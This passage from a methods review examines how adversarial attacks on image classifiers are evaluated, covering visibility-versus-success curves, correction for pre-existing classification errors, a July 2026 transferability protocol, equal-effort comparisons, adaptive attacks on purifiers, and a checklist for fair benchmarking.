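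Li and colleagues plot this curve, and all the rival low-visibility attacks fall on its worse side. But each rival appears as a single point at its default settings, so the plot can't show how it performs at other strengths. A fair plot needs a curve for every attack. A tester can vary ε for norm-bounded attacks, the limit on the latent for ACA, and the amount of added noise for TRAIL. Natural Color Fool has no setting for the strength of its main change, the new palette, but a tester could move the colours part of the way towards it.

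A curve still needs a measure of visibility, so it doesn't replace human ratings. It is probably most practical to draw the curves with two computed measures and collect human ratings at two or three points on each curve. If one attack has a higher success rate at every level of visibility, matching the attacks exactly matters little. If the curves cross, the better attack depends on how much change the viewer will tolerate. Testers should measure visibility on all the images, including the failures, because an attack that succeeds only on fragile images may need only small changes to fool the model on them.

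### Errors that were there before the attack

At the low end of such a curve, much of the apparent success may be ordinary classification error. Li and colleagues found that SSAH examples made on MobileNet-v2 had a 7.7% success rate on ResNet-50. Yuan and colleagues found that ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.5% of the same set of photographs without any attack. The two teams may have used different weights, but if the error rates were similar, SSAH hardly transferred.

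A reader can often correct for this. Let *a* be the share of images that the model gets wrong after the attack, and *c* the share that it gets wrong before. If every image that was wrong stays wrong, the success rate on initially correct images is

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c} .$$

Take Natural Color Fool, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the target. JPEG compression raises both its success rate and the clean error. The corrected rates without and with compression are

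$$\frac{57.7 - 11.4}{100 - 11.4} \approx 52.3\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{62.6 - 17.4}{100 - 17.4} \approx 54.7\% .$$

The table applies the same correction to other results from Yuan and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Defence | Clean error | Reported success | Success on initially correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | None | 11.4 | 57.7 | 52.3 |
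| Natural Color Fool | JPEG | 17.4 | 62.6 | 54.7 |
| Natural Color Fool | NRP | 16.8 | 66.2 | 59.4 |
| Natural Color Fool | ComDefend | 28.2 | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| ReColorAdv | None | 11.4 | 19.9 | 9.6 |
| ReColorAdv | JPEG | 17.4 | 26.9 | 11.5 |
| cAdv | None | 11.4 | 23.4 | 13.5 |
| cAdv | Greyscale | 26.7 | 27.8 | 1.5 |

For ReColorAdv, the correction reduces JPEG's apparent gain from 7.0 points to about 1.9. For cAdv, it reverses the conclusion. Greyscale conversion lowers the corrected success rate from 13.5% to 1.5%, even though the uncorrected rate rises slightly, because nearly all the errors on grey images would have happened without the attack.

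Subtracting the clean error isn't enough to compare attack success across defences, because a defence can also change how many images the model classifies correctly before the attack. With JPEG, Natural Color Fool succeeds on a slightly larger share of those images than it does without a defence. Subtraction shows a fall from 46.3 to 45.2 points because JPEG leaves fewer of them to attack. Using the share matters more for ComDefend and NRP, where it rises by 10.8 and 7.1 points. For those two defences, Yuan and colleagues' claim that processing can help the attack has more support than subtraction suggests. They propose that the processing damages features such as feathers and so lowers the model's confidence in the true class. The attack would then more easily change the prediction on images the model still classifies correctly.

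The corrected figures are minimums because an attack sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one by accident. For each such case, the attack must have caused an error on one more of the other images to reach the same total. The 2.5-point gain for JPEG could also be due to chance, since there were fewer than 900 images. Image-by-image results would resolve both uncertainties, but papers rarely include them.

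The comparison is cleaner if it uses only images that every system (the classifier plus any defence in front of it) classifies correctly before the attack. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 images that four ordinary convolutional networks all classified correctly. They didn't apply this filter to the adversarially trained models, so those models had error rates of around 20% before any attack.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues say they use the stricter rule, testing on 500 images that all the surrogate and target systems classify correctly. Their purifier results evidently don't follow it, because accuracy on unattacked images is 100% without a purifier but ranges from 87.0% to 97.8% with one. For example, ordinary PGD has a success rate of 6.0% against DiffPure, but 4.8% of unattacked images are also misclassified with DiffPure in place.

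Filtering selects easy images, so it probably understates how often the attack would work on ordinary photographs. If the purifier adds random noise, the tester should also run each clean image several times and report the remaining error.

### The protocol of July 2026

Transferability is usually tested with an untargeted attack at 16/255. In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues argued that this is too permissive, because a change that large may damage the image enough to cause errors in many models without exploiting any weakness the models share. Their main test therefore uses an untargeted attack at 4/255. A second test uses a targeted attack at 16/255, since they consider general damage unlikely to produce one particular wrong label. Each attack uses a single surrogate model. They also tried targeted attacks at 4/255, but don't recommend them as a main test because almost nothing transferred.

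The next table gives average success rates, in per cent, on three unseen models (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) for examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50. AWT adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack, and BFA disrupts its internal features. The last column shows how often the targeted attack worked on ResNet-50 itself.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 16/255, on the surrogate |
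|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 61.8 |
| AWT | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 27.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 100.0 |

OPS still has the highest success rate at the smaller budget, but rates of around 50% fall below 10%. An operator worried about barely visible changes who relied on the usual test would badly overestimate the threat.

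Wang, Zheng and colleagues have weaker evidence that distortion explains the difference. In their tests, PGD at 16/255 had an average success rate of 6.2% with the ordinary ResNet-50 as its surrogate, but 78.5% on ordinary models with an adversarially trained Swin-B. This is a very good reason to test several surrogates, but it doesn't show that distortion caused the errors, because PGD had the same budget both times and rarely succeeded in one case. A direct check would use a change of the same size and smoothness that isn't designed to fool a model, such as the attack's own perturbation turned upside down. For a colour attack, the control could be a realistic palette picked at random without using the surrogate.

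The targeted results also understate how well some attacks work. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list ten steps for their attacks on classifiers, whereas the 2026 benchmark used 300 for targeted attacks. AWT and BFA rarely produced the target label even on the surrogate used to craft them, so their near-zero transfer is partly due to attacks that hadn't converged. A tester should confirm that an attack has converged before concluding that it doesn't transfer.

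Only part of this protocol works for semantic attacks. A recolouring can't stay within 4/255, but a semantic attacker can aim at a particular label. A targeted result is harder to explain as the effect of strange colours in general. People would still have to check that the attack hasn't turned the object into the target class.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also adjust for targets that resist every attack, by dividing PGD's transfer rate by its white-box rate on the same target. This ratio is useful for comparing targets but can mislead when comparing attacks. When they transferred examples from an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, PGD succeeded 6.8% of the time and OPS 8.8%. Their white-box rates on the ResNet-50 were 32.2% for PGD and 13.4% for OPS. The ratios would be 0.21 and 0.66, so OPS would seem three times as transferable, mainly because it is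 a weak white-box attack. Dividing both transfer rates by the highest known white-box rate on that target would avoid this.

### Equal effort

Zhao and colleagues found that about half of earlier studies combined a new attack with an old one and compared the combination with the old attack alone. The combination usually does better, but that doesn't show the new attack is better than the old one. For example, the original tests of the translation-invariant attack combined it with input diversity without showing which of the two works better alone. Rankings can also be distorted when attacks compute gradients on different numbers of input copies.

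Settings that look minor can matter as much. Zhao and colleagues trained one generator with perturbation budgets from 4 to 32 pixel levels and tested every version at 16. The training budget changed transfer by about 25%.

Testers should publish both gradient counts and running times, because either can mislead on its own. PGDTransfer and DiffPGD took similar times per image, 2.3 and 2.2 minutes, but PGDTransfer averages five random runs of the purifier at each step and DiffPGD uses one. The extra runs presumably add little time because all five happen in parallel. Some of PGDTransfer's lead over DiffPGD, 80.4% against 66.0%, may come from the extra gradients.

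Semantic attacks can take far longer to run than norm-bounded ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, the semantic attack ACA took more than 3,000 times as long as the norm-bounded attack PGD on the same graphics card. An attacker with that much time could run a much stronger norm-bounded attack, with many copies, many restarts and several surrogates. A semantic method should have to beat that stronger attack.

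### Real files, named models and separate attackers

AdvAD-X, a further version of AdvAD, fooled ResNet-50 on 100.0% of images with an average L-infinity distance of 0.002, about half a pixel level. Li and colleagues fed these images to the model as unrounded numbers, which they present as an ideal case because saving the images would round away any change of less than half a level. For any claim about uploaded pictures, the tester should save each image in a lossless 8-bit format and reload it before measuring success or visibility.

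The choice of target weights can decide whether a defence looks useful. In white-box tests, AdvDrop, another low-visibility attack, fooled an adversarially trained Inception-v3 93.7% of the time and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B 37.3% of the time. It fooled an ordinary ConvNeXt 96.9% of the time, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the lower rate. Someone who tested only the older robust model, Inception-v3, could conclude that adversarial training is nearly worthless. Papers should therefore name the exact weights, not just call a model "adversarially trained", and should include recent weights in their tests.

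Results for attackers who plan for a defence also need their own columns. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran all their purifier tests at 4/255. The ordinary attacker ignored the purifier, while the adaptive attacker optimised through a three-step diffusion purifier that was not among the targets. The table gives success rates in per cent, not corrected for clean error.

| Purifier | Clean error | Ordinary PGD | PGDTransfer |
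|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 |

The adaptive attacker here knew the kind of defence but not the exact one, which is a realistic middle case. How much this knowledge helps depends on the defence the attacker uses as a stand-in. When the attacker planned for a simple averaging filter instead, success against DiffPure was only 7.4%. The attacker always had access to the ResNet-50 classifier behind the purifier, so these tests measure transfer between purifiers, not to an unseen classifier. A paper should state separately what the attacker knows about the purifier and about the classifier.

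Averages can hide these distinctions. The 80.4% for PGDTransfer, the adaptive attack, includes the classifier without a purifier, and so does the 25.7% that Wang, Zheng and colleagues report for ordinary PGD. Excluding that case lowers the PGDTransfer average only slightly, to 79.5%, but cuts the ordinary PGD average by more than a third, to 16.5%.

### A checklist for a new paper

Readers can use the following table to judge a paper's comparison. The rows on visibility, clean errors and effort matter most for a claim that one attack family beats the other.

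| Item | What a fair comparison reports | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Success at several strengths of each attack, with human ratings at a few points | A larger change passes for a better method |
| True label | Human checks that the altered image keeps its class | A changed object counts as a success |
| Clean errors | Images that every full system first gets right, or the clean error beside each result | Ordinary mistakes count as successes |
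| Control | An unaimed change of similar size and smoothness | General damage looks like a shared weakness |
| Goal | Untargeted and targeted results in separate tables | Easy successes hide hard failures |
| Surrogates | Several designs, at least one adversarially trained, all left out of transfer averages | One lucky or unlucky surrogate decides the ranking |
| Targets | Exact weights, including recent robust models | An outdated defence stands in for all defences |
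| Effort | Equal gradient counts, running times and proof of convergence | Extra computation looks like a better idea |
| Files | Images saved to 8 bits and reloaded | The attack disappears when someone saves the picture |
| Attacker's knowledge | Separate results for ignoring the defence, planning for a similar one and planning for the exact one, each with a known and an unseen classifier | An untested defence looks strong |
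| Precision | Number of images, margins of error and repeated runs for random defences | Chance differences become rankings |
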